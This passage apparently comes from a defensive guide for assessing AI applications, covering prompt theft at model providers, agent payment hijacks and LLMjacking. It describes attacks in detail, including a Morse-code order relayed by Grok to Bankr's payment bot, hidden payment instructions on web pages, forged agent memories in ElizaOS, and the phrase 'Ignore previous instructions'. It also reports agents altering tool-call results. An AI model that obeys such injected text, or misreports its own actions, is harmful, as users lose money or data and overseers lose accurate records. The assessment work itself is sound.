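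The researchers sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake AWS keys. Each of these planted secrets, called canaries, appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used one must have obtained the contents of that prompt.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the break-ins in most detail. The earliest began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the intruders until the researchers told them. In the largest, an attacker stole a couple of hundred keys that the researchers had planted. The researchers had sent each key in one request to one provider, during a few short windows in late October. The attacker took every request sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where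 it first arrived. The attacker tried some keys within hours, looked for stored files and further secrets, and attempted to create new users to keep access, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS in the process.

User data has also leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices and kept customers' prompts. They used standard logging and exploited no vulnerability, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Dragos also reported that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had fetched the links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

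A login with a planted key is strong evidence of theft, because a legitimate system has no reason to use the key. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because an automatic abuse scanner might follow it, but a visit long after the request suggests that someone kept the prompt. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The test misses any thief who reads a prompt without using the key or opening the link, so three breached providers is a minimum for the services tested. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests. This is a reasonable inference from traffic on the same servers, but it can't be confirmed with the canaries.

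OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many model providers, responded on 22 November. It removed three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) and notified all potentially affected customers, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of the 125 endpoints lost that status only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December.

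ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* is more cautious: these companies have published disclosures, but neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has linked them to the removals. The disclosures are useful either way, because ENTER.CO's summary of them describes three quite different failures:

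- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests to another company, the model developer MiniMax, between 28 May and 11 November.

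A retention limit would have helped protect the stored samples, since an outsider can't download what the provider has deleted. It would not have stopped an attacker from copying requests as they arrived. In Moore's words, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An assessor should ask which companies see the text as well as how long they keep it. The contract may not name every company. Dragos found a router that had been forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without notice to customers.

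Routers are themselves a risk because they handle requests, responses and credentials as plain text. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* covers an earlier study, from April 2026, in which 17 free routers interacted with AWS keys that researchers had planted. One router altered instructions only after 50 requests had passed normally, so a short trial before signing a contract would not have revealed the problem.

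### Alibaba Cloud: a request from the service operator

In the cases so far, an intruder sought the data, or a company handling data it had promised not to keep. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned text asking his AI agent for information about his computer and his work. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that he had been making ordinary queries about his cloud services for about an hour when some calls returned instructions to supply the computer's login name, an email address, the public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's name, model, task, instructions and tools.

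Alibaba Cloud confirmed it had sent such prompts. It said frequent calls through an agent had triggered a control against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and said "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts."

Some of what happened is unclear. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could get the prompt with a single request that carried the tool's identifier. He ran his tests from one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no sign that any agent complied. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

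This was an attempt to extract data, and it fits the definition of indirect prompt injection whatever the sender's motive. The text included a request to the agent for its instructions and the location of the code, and nobody asked the developer. Neither detail had any bearing on his queries. The company had a plausible reason to want some of the other information, because online services often collect technical details to tell abusive traffic from normal use, and Alibaba Cloud would have seen the public IP address anyway. The details requested would mostly help someone identify the user or plan a further attack, and losing them is much less serious than losing a mailbox.

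The developer confirmed that the response came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A certificate identifies the sender but doesn't give it the right to direct the agent. Assessors should therefore treat a tool's replies as untrusted input even when a reputable company runs the tool, and should check whether the agent can send that company more data than a query needs. A list of approved destinations may not prevent this, since the company's domain is likely to be on it.

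### A checklist for scale, signs and first steps

The likely size of a leak depends on these questions:

- Whose data can the credentials read? A token limited to one user's calendar exposes much less than a database login that covers every customer.
- How many users can one theft reach? A copied token store may open every connected account.
- How much can the exit carry? An export function can move thousands of records in one query.
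- Does the data include passwords or keys? If so, the loss may extend to systems that the application never touched.
- How long could the theft continue unnoticed? The Drift thieves had at least ten days, and intruders stayed inside model providers for months.
- Which other companies receive or store the text? Each router and model provider adds another place from which someone could take it.

The signs of data theft depend on how the attacker gets the data. If the attacker has hijacked the model, an investigator can look for page requests that contain unusually long strings, runs of requests to nearly identical addresses, unexpected images or links in replies, and notes or calendar events that the user didn't ask for. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer will need the vendor's logs.

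When tokens are stolen, the evidence is in the connected service's logs. Larsen and colleagues advise looking for unfamiliar client software, connections from the anonymity network Tor and unusual activity by the integration's account. In the Drift theft, the thieves ran a series of record counts before the bulk exports. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

Canaries can reveal a theft that leaves no other obvious trace. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests placing a fake AWS key among real credential files, or a decoy server entry in an agent's configuration with automatic connection switched off. Planted links produce the most false alarms, because people click them and indexing programs fetch them. A fake key is better when someone must decide quickly whether an alert is real.

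Once there is good reason to suspect a leak, the first steps are:

1. Cut off the exit. Disable the affected connection or outbound tool, and save the logs and the text the model read before anyone resets the application.
2. Revoke the tokens and keys at the services that issued them. Deleting them from the application leaves a thief's copies working. Include every connection the supplier held, since the first estimate of the damage may be too narrow, as it was with Drift.
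3. Search the exposed data for passwords and keys, replace any that turn up, and check whether anyone has used them. Network Security Magazine gives the same advice to anyone who has sent secrets through third-party model hosts since July 2026.
4. Find and remove the injected text, including copies in saved notes and memory. Otherwise the leak may resume as soon as someone reconnects the tool.
5. Work out which users' data the attacker could reach and tell them what it contained, so that they can replace their own credentials and watch for fraud.

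## Judging whether money can be moved without consent

A company may be unable to recover an unauthorised payment, whereas it can replace a stolen password. To judge whether an attacker could cause such a payment, an assessor can start at the program that sends the money and work backwards, asking at each step why the program accepted the payment order and whose text it came from.

### The Grok and Bankr transfer

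On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $150,000 or more, from a cryptocurrency wallet without stealing its keys. The wallet belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The transfer went through Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing orders as ordinary posts. The attacker's text became a payment in four steps:

1. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.
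2. The wallet came to hold a Bankr Club Membership NFT. An NFT (non-fungible token) is a unique item on a blockchain, and this one reportedly worked like a membership card that gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds.
3. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok translated it in a public reply, which contained a plain order to send the tokens and a tag that alerted Bankr's bot.
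4. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker's address.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* places the weakness in the handoff between Grok and Bankr's bot. Translating Morse code is harmless, and the bot was supposed to obey the account that posted the order. The bot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it could identify the account that sent an order but not who had written it. A filter for injected text on Bankr's side would have had little to detect, because the order was short, clear and from the right account.

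The attacker deleted the original message, and CryptoSlate could not review it directly, so the exact wording is uncertain. Reports also differ on the value of the transfer. CryptoSlate puts it at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives both roughly $150,000 and about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000.

The disagreement about the NFT matters more to an assessor. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker identified it in the wallet before the incident, while BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it to the wallet. Both could be true if the attacker sent it earlier. Anyone can send a token to a public wallet address without the owner's agreement, so if the attacker sent this one, an outsider could raise the wallet's permissions. An assessor should check whether anything a stranger can send to an application changes what the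 application is allowed to do.

The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. 0xDeployer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's version. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details, which would mean the recovery depended on his failure to hide his identity.

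According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, so that nobody could use one model to pass orders to the other. The developers didn't carry this safeguard over when they rewrote the agent. Testing each new version with a payment order sent from Grok's account would have revealed the omission.

Bankr has since blocked Grok again, more strictly. It also offers account owners restricted API keys, limits on which internet addresses can use a key, and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. The address limits wouldn't have helped because the order came through X. The switch would have, but Grok's wallet had no administrator to turn it on. Blocking Grok by name may also leave the same route open through another chatbot that posts publicly and has a Bankr wallet.

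### Payment instructions on live websites

The Bankr attacker targeted one wallet, but other people have put payment instructions on web pages, where any agent that can pay might read them. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions to AI systems that the security firm Forcepoint had found on ten live websites by April 2026. Two of the ten concerned money. One, in an HTML comment (a part of the page's code that browsers don't display), told the agent to send $5,000 through a PayPal link and listed the steps for completing the payment. The other directed agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payment processor. Sewani documents no completed payment through either link.

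He thinks the exact amount and detailed steps show that the PayPal instruction was meant for immediate use. That's plausible, but a prankster could also specify an amount, and some of the other instructions in his collection look like jokes, including one to write a poem about corn. Forcepoint also found the pages by searching for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", which probably turned up the cruder attempts. Google published a similar search that week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, it drew on 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month but left out social media, where the Bankr attack took place.

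A careful thief would word the instruction as an ordinary step in the agent's task. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a site that did this. The site posed as documentation for a software library and was filled with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem might find it. According to off-screen text, the agent could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. It could pay through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to a fixed address, after which the page produced a fake licence key. The same false offer appeared in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary meant for search engines. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each of which led to a similar site.

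Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse and pay, in a sandbox with no real money. The agent's instructions were to help developers with coding problems and didn't mention buying anything. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports only a yes or no for each model, so the results don't show how often these four would pay.

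A $3 payment would pass under almost any spending limit that still let an agent buy things, so the sandbox's lack of a limit does little to weaken the test. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspects the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to stay under such limits and avoid fraud alerts. Removing the payment tool from an agent that only needs to read documentation would have prevented the payment with all 26 models.

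The other campaign Zscaler described did not involve a payment request. A fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden text telling models to rank it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake as genuine when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was the only source. No model accepted it when the real DeBank site was also in the context. An agent that trusts a fake financial site may then send money or credentials there. A developer can reduce this risk by supplying the correct address for each financial service instead of letting the agent search for it.

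It is not clear that any agent has lost money to the licence scam. The attacker's Ethereum address had received payments, but they were larger than the 0.0012 ETH the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the address in earlier scams. Even a payment of the exact amount wouldn't prove that an agent had paid, because the site showed the same offer to human visitors. The mismatched amounts don't rule out losses either, since payments through Stripe wouldn't appear on the blockchain.

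The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in its AI incident database, nevertheless describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own report documents no payment by an agent outside the sandbox, so the entry should not be included in a count of past losses.

### Delayed attacks through stored memory

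The malicious text doesn't have to be near the payment. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed over $25 million in total.

The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, gave an ElizaOS bot an X account and a wallet. Their first attack was simply a reply on X asking the bot to send them 0.001 ETH. The bot sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. The attack stopped working when they marked text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it.

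They then used the bot's memory to get around this defence. ElizaOS kept one history of conversations for all its users and platforms and supplied parts of it to the model as context. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent the bot a message on Discord, a chat service. It contained a false record of earlier conversation, including instructions about where to send transfers, and ended with a harmless question.
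2. The bot answered the question and stored the entire message.
3. Later, a different user asked the bot on X to send ETH to someone.
4. The bot retrieved the false record along with the rest of its history and sent the ETH to the attacker's address.

The researchers ran this version on a test network. In another test, they wrote the false record directly into a different agent's database, as an intruder with access could. That agent also redirected a user's transfer.

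ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, responded that administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays. Patlan answered that when the administrator orders a transfer, "the money will be sent to the attacker", as Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* reports. Patlan is right about authentication, because the user who lost the money had asked for a payment, so checking who made the request would not have helped. Validation could still work if code that doesn't read the agent's memory compares the final address with the one the user gave.

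Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to measure how often false memories mislead models. Its main part has 135 tasks, such as trading tokens or voting on a proposal, and 564 attack cases. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with attacks that came either through data that a tool returned or through memory. More capable models resisted both kinds of attack better. Attacks through tool data almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but attacks through memory still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model.

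Stronger system prompts greatly reduced attacks through tool data but did much less against false memories. One of these prompts told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction, but some false memories claimed that the user had already approved the action, and agents often went ahead. The rule was only text that the model could disregard, like the list of permitted addresses in TicketOracle's hardened prompt.

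The 55.1% success rate comes from tests in which the researchers put each false memory straight into the model's context. A real attacker would also have to get the agent to store the text and later retrieve it. If that worked half the time, the overall success rate would be about 28%. The models tested are also old, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a current model. But the design flaw in ElizaOS, which let one user's message become part of the context for another user's payment, didn't depend on the model.

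Training helped much more than prompting. After the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on examples that included false memories, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or about two of the 121 attacks tested. Those attacks targeted simple one-step tasks and were of the same general kind as the ones in training. Nobody tried to design new attacks against the trained model, so the low rate may not hold against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text.

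A list of approved payees, enforced in code, would block the redirected transfer whatever the model did. Patlan and colleagues note that such a list works poorly for people who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker who can edit the list can defeat it. They also suggest confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, but only as a last resort, because it removes much of the benefit of automation. For large payments to new payees, losing that benefit seems acceptable.

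### A hidden item in the shopping cart

A shopping agent can pay the right shop and still buy something for an attacker. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described how this might happen with agents that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for automated shopping that Google announced in January 2026. The team used language models to help write the scenario and doesn't claim to have seen such an attack.

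In the scenario, a shopping agent visits a website that lists discount codes. Hidden text on the page gets the agent to add a $100 digital gift card to the user's cart, with the attacker's email address as the recipient. The agent prepares a mandate, a signed record of what the user has allowed it to buy. The user's screen shows only the total price, and the agent may describe the extra amount as tax or fees. The user approves it, and the shop emails the gift card to the attacker.

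The amount would stand out on a $40 order but might not on a $1,500 one. More importantly, a list of approved payees wouldn't help, because the payment goes to a genuine shop the user chose. The approval screen would have to show every item and delivery address, taken from the shop's own copy of the cart. A user who signs the mandate hasn't knowingly agreed to buy the gift card if the screen hid it.

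Unit 42 also imagines attackers getting agents to claim refunds without returning the goods, with up to 10,000 false returns in an hour. This could only work if the shop's system let an agent skip the check that the goods had been sent back. A shop that requires a scan from the delivery company before every refund would reject these requests, whatever the agent had read.

### Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde

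Three other agents have sent away large sums. These cases are useful for estimating losses, but none clearly involves an outsider hijacking a model to take money without permission.

In November 2024, the organisers of a game called Freysa released an agent with a pool of prize money and invited people to pay to try to talk it into giving the money away. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that anyone could read the agent's instructions and source code. After 482 messages from 195 participants, one player got the model to treat its transfer tool as a way to accept money, and it paid out the whole pool. Willison values the prize at about $45,000, and The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) at about $47,000.

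The organisers had agreed in advance to pay whoever succeeded, so this wasn't theft. But only one of 482 messages succeeded, a rate of about 0.2%, which would look very good for the defender in a security test. That one success still lost the whole pool, because a single transfer could empty it. Freysa's players also had to pay for each message, with the price reaching $444.36 by the end, whereas a criminal can send thousands of emails for almost nothing.

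AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55.5 ETH, or $100,000, on 18 March 2025. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's developer, known as rxbt, said that a hacker had got into a secure control panel and queued two malicious replies, and that nobody had manipulated the agent. The team paused the panel and moved to new keys, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). However, posts from AIXBT's account said that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH", which suggests prompt injection.

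The developer's explanation is more credible than the agent's. The agent's output also put the loss at only 30 ETH and, after the developer's statement, no longer included the claim that the agent had been baited. However, the developer had an interest in defending the product, and no independent investigation has confirmed his explanation. If it is correct, the attacker took over the application's controls rather than hijacking the model.

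An agent's own explanation is weak evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An assessor should therefore rely on records that the agent cannot edit, such as a bank statement or the blockchain.

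In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and let it trade and post on X. Strangers created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that a man then asked the agent for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars, for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent tried to send him about $300 in tokens but by mistake sent its entire holding, worth about $441,000 on paper.

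A crash caused the transfer. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash) describes how the model service rejected the agent's requests because a tool name was too long, and Pash started a new session. The new session had no record that the agent already owned about 52 million tokens. When the agent bought a few more to give away, it checked its balance, mistook the full amount for the new purchase and sent it all.

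The man's story may well have been false, but he asked for 4 SOL and could not have known about the lost memory. A cap on the size of a gift would have prevented most of the loss whether the cause was a trick or a fault. He reportedly sold the tokens for only about $40,000 because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price. An estimate of a loss in a thinly traded token should include both its value on paper and what the holder could have sold it for.

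### What decides the size of the loss

An agent's payment authority can extend beyond the balance in its wallet. An attacker may be able to spend up to the limit on a credit card, and if a wallet refills from a bank account, the losses can exceed its balance at any one moment. The personal assistant described earlier has a £500 wallet and asks for confirmation only for payments above £200, so an attacker can empty it in three payments of £200, £200 and £100. If the wallet refills once an hour, an attack that runs unnoticed for ten hours can take about £5,000. Someone who steals the wallet keys of all 10,000 users could take up to £5 million, even with no refills.

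Restrictions on payees reduce the loss only if they specify the final recipient. Allowing any payment through PayPal or Stripe allows payments to nearly anyone with an account there, including the people behind the pages that Forcepoint and Zscaler found. An approved shop may sell gift cards, and an approved marketplace may let an attacker register as a seller. The restriction should therefore cover the individual recipient and, where the goods can be used like cash, the delivery address.

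How easily someone can reverse a payment depends on the payment method. A cardholder can dispute a charge, although the shop may then bear the loss. A bank can sometimes stop a transfer that hasn't gone through or ask the receiving bank to return it, but instant transfers leave little time. Nobody can ordinarily cancel a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain, so the victim usually depends on the recipient, an exchange or the police to get the money back. Even when a payment can be reversed, the goods may already be gone, as with a gift card that the attacker has spent.

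Speed matters because an agent can pay in seconds, at any hour, and the recipient can move the money on just as fast. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about 15 minutes. A daily check of the accounts would have been too late in that case, but it could stop a slow series of small payments.

Small payments can add up to a large loss. It would take 50,000 payments of $3 to match the lowest estimate of the Bankr loss. That is a lot for one wallet but less implausible for a web page that many people's agents visit, and few victims would bother to report losing $3. A limit on each payment does not prevent this. Hua and colleagues put the cap on each payment under one rule and limits on the cumulative amount and the number of actions under another, so an assessor should look for both.

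### Signs of an attack and first steps

No single sign proves that someone has manipulated a payment, but these justify stopping the agent and checking:

- A payment to a new payee soon after the agent read a web page, message or document from outside.
- A purchase during a task that didn't call for one, such as a licence fee while the agent was fixing code.
- A payee or delivery address that differs from the one in the user's request.
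- Several payments just below the confirmation threshold, or many small ones to the same recipient.
- Cart items that the user didn't ask for, or a total that is higher than the listed items explain.
- A change in the wallet's permissions, especially after it receives an unexpected token.
- A difference between the agent's account of a payment and the bank's or blockchain's record.

The first step is to revoke the agent's payment access at the bank, card issuer or wallet service. Telling the agent to stop is unreliable, because the model may still have the attacker's text in its context. Switching the agent off won't stop someone who has stolen the credentials. Users should also pause their own payments through the agent, since a false memory stored in it can redirect a genuine payment.

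The next steps depend on the payment method:

| Payment method | Do immediately | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Freeze the card and any virtual card or stored card token that the agent uses. | Ask the shop to cancel the order or disable the gift card, and report the charge to the card issuer. |
| Bank transfer | Call the bank's fraud line. Ask it to stop pending payments and contact the receiving bank about those already sent. | Withdraw the application's access to the account, and check for new payees and scheduled payments. |
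| Blockchain | If the attacker may have the wallet's key, move the remaining funds to a new wallet whose key the agent has never held. If the attacker only hijacked the agent, disable the route through which it takes orders. | Revoke any permissions that let other programs spend the wallet's tokens. Give the transaction details to exchanges and token issuers, some of which can freeze funds, and to the police. |

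The order of steps is different for a blockchain wallet because its owner can't cancel a stolen private key. Anyone who has copied the key can use it while the wallet contains money. Changing an API key may also fail to block the route the attacker used. For a wallet like Grok's, which took orders from posts on X, the owner would need to stop it from accepting those orders or secure the X account.

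The advice on saving records and removing injected text after a data leak applies here too. The investigator should also save the payment requests and the payment service's records and, before anyone reconnects the agent, correct any permissions that changed. A small test payment to a known account can then show whether the money still goes where the user sends it, if someone checks the recipient in the bank's or blockchain's records.

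## Judging whether the application can be used to produce harmful content in bulk

Someone who wants harmful content in bulk needs access to the model, not the user's data or money. The model can write scam letters or draw sexual images of real people much faster than a person could. Attackers usually get such content from somebody else's application through credential takeover. An attacker can also hijack an application so that it delivers harmful messages to its own users, who have more reason to trust it than a stranger's email.

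### LLMjacking as a business

LLMjacking is the use or resale of someone else's paid model access through stolen credentials. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the term in 2024 after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Model providers charge for use, so a heavy user can save a lot by making someone else pay. The business usually works like this:

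1. The seller collects credentials. Developers sometimes leave API keys in code that they publish, and thieves run programs that search for them. Other keys come from break-ins.
2. The seller tests each key with a few small requests to see whether it works and which models it opens.
3. The seller puts the working keys behind a proxy, a server that receives customers' requests and forwards them to the model provider with a stolen key attached. If one key stops working, the proxy can use another.
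4. Customers send their prompts to the proxy, often for a fee.

The provider can't easily tell whether fifty people are sharing a stolen key or its owner is using it heavily, and the provider doesn't have the names of the people sharing it.

This arrangement suits prohibited content particularly well. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against one group of resellers, customers must meet eligibility criteria and give accurate contact details to use the service. Classifiers check prompts and outputs, and Microsoft normally keeps both for up to 30 days to look for abuse. If it confirms abuse, it emails the customer, usually lets them explain or fix the problem, and may suspend their access.

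When the key is stolen, the company that lost it gets the warning and the bill, and a suspension can take its product offline. The person who wrote the prompts loses nothing and can continue with the proxy's next key.

The provider's filters still apply to someone using a stolen key, so the thief needs a jailbreak or a weakly filtered model. But Microsoft lets approved customers loosen the filters or turn off abuse monitoring, and it stores no prompts from customers who turn monitoring off. A hospital might ask for monitoring to be turned off so that patients' details stay private. Anyone who stole the hospital's key would presumably get the same settings, so an assessor should treat a key with loosened filters or no abuse monitoring as more dangerous than an ordinary one.

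### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. It concluded that the keys were stolen and linked their use to a group it tracks as Storm-2139. Most public information about the group comes from Microsoft's complaint and blog posts, and the complaint contains allegations rather than court findings.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a post from February 2025, divides the network's members into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

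The tools consisted of a program in which the user typed a description of an image, and a proxy that attached a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft. A user needed no programming skill. The program also reported when Microsoft's filters had rejected a request, which, Microsoft alleges, helped the group work out how to get around the filters. Images from the service carry a hidden label that identifies where they came from, but the group's system could replace it, so an investigator can't rule out a company's account as the source of an image just because the image lacks that label.

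The amended complaint of 27 February 2025 names four people:

| Defendant | Alias | Apparent residence | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran | Controlled the image program's code and website, and held stolen keys |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong | Maintained a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, with what appear to be stolen Google credentials |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom | Ran a proxy for Azure and other companies' models, with stolen credentials |
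| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam | Ran a proxy for Azure and other companies' models, with stolen credentials |

Microsoft also linked an unnamed person in Illinois to the original proxy software and another in Austria to a website the group used. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Of seven unnamed users, four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three got into the service but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, so some customers of a resale service may simply want cheap access.

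Microsoft puts the output at "thousands of harmful images" and gives no exact count. As an alternative to its actual losses, it asks for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million on each of two claims. An act of circumvention isn't the same as an image, so the 2,500 can't be used as a count of images. The complaint also doesn't give the total cost to the customers whose keys the group used. The sender of an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a proxy with over 3,500 users, but may have wanted to shift blame to a rival, so that number deserves little weight.

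To explain how the group got the keys, Microsoft said in its post that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources. In the complaint it filed the same day, it said it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from breaches. Both accounts can be true if only some of the keys came from public sources, so a company that finds no keys in its public code can't assume that its keys are safe.

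The defendants allegedly used the stolen access from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. Microsoft ended that access by invalidating and replacing the customers' keys, but alleges that the group continued its scheme until at least January 2025. Replacing a key blocks only that key, and the seller can look for others.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants on 19 December 2024, according to the filing date in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025. According to Microsoft, members then began to blame one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to accuse others. In February, Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United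 States and abroad.

The current status of the case is less clear. As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions against cybercrime, still mentioned only the court order and the domain seizures for this group. The list includes arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added any in this case that it could announce. Sealed charges or an unreported settlement remain possible.

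### From leaked keys to a discount marketplace

The security company Permiso had already recorded an example of how customers of a resale service might use a hijacked account. In 2024, its researchers deliberately exposed an AWS key and logged the prompts that followed. Over two days, they recorded more than 75,000 successful calls to models, almost all for sexual role play. Some involved the sexual abuse of children. Without the logs, Permiso would have seen only a large bill and the number of requests, not what people had generated.

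An intruder can reach the model quickly. Sysdig reported in February 2026 that someone had found AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage, gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and then called several models through the victim's account. A company that reviews its model spending even once a day would notice such an intrusion too late to stop the intruder from using the models.

Some sellers don't need a key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business that looks for AI servers that accept requests from anyone. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks. They set up honeypots, decoy servers that look like real AI systems, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

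The operation they describe has three parts. Automated scanners search the internet for unprotected servers. Machines linked to a site called silver.inc then test the servers, an average of two to eight hours after public scans, to find out which models they run and how good the answers are. The site then sells access to models from more than 30 providers, at discounts of 40 to 60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal. Cohen and Fogel attribute it to someone who uses the name Hecker, largely because that name appears on the site's administration page and the site shares infrastructure with another of his services.

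If a customer pays $50 for model use that normally costs $100, the seller keeps the $50 and the victim pays the $100. The seller can undercut legitimate suppliers and still profit. Such low prices will attract people with no interest in prohibited content, so a company that discovers LLMjacking shouldn't assume it knows what the buyers generated.

The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of how many thefts took place. The servers were decoys, and Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to multiple attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which it could use to reach a company's files, databases and internal systems. The connection between the scanners and the marketplace is also uncertain, since silver.inc may have done its own scanning or read the results of public scans. The decoys do show that attempts to exploit an exposed server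 begin within hours of its appearance in public scan results.

An exposed server can pose a greater risk of harmful content than a leaked key. A company that runs an open model on its own machine, with a program such as Ollama, has no outside provider to filter the output or notice abuse. The only limits are the ones the company has set up and the speed of its hardware.

### A hijacked assistant that addresses its own users

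An attacker who hijacks an application can use it to deliver content as well as write it. In an April 2026 test, the security firm Blue41 showed that a €0.02 transfer could make an assistant from the Dutch online bank bunq deliver a phishing message, which tries to trick someone into giving away credentials or money. The flaw has since been repaired.

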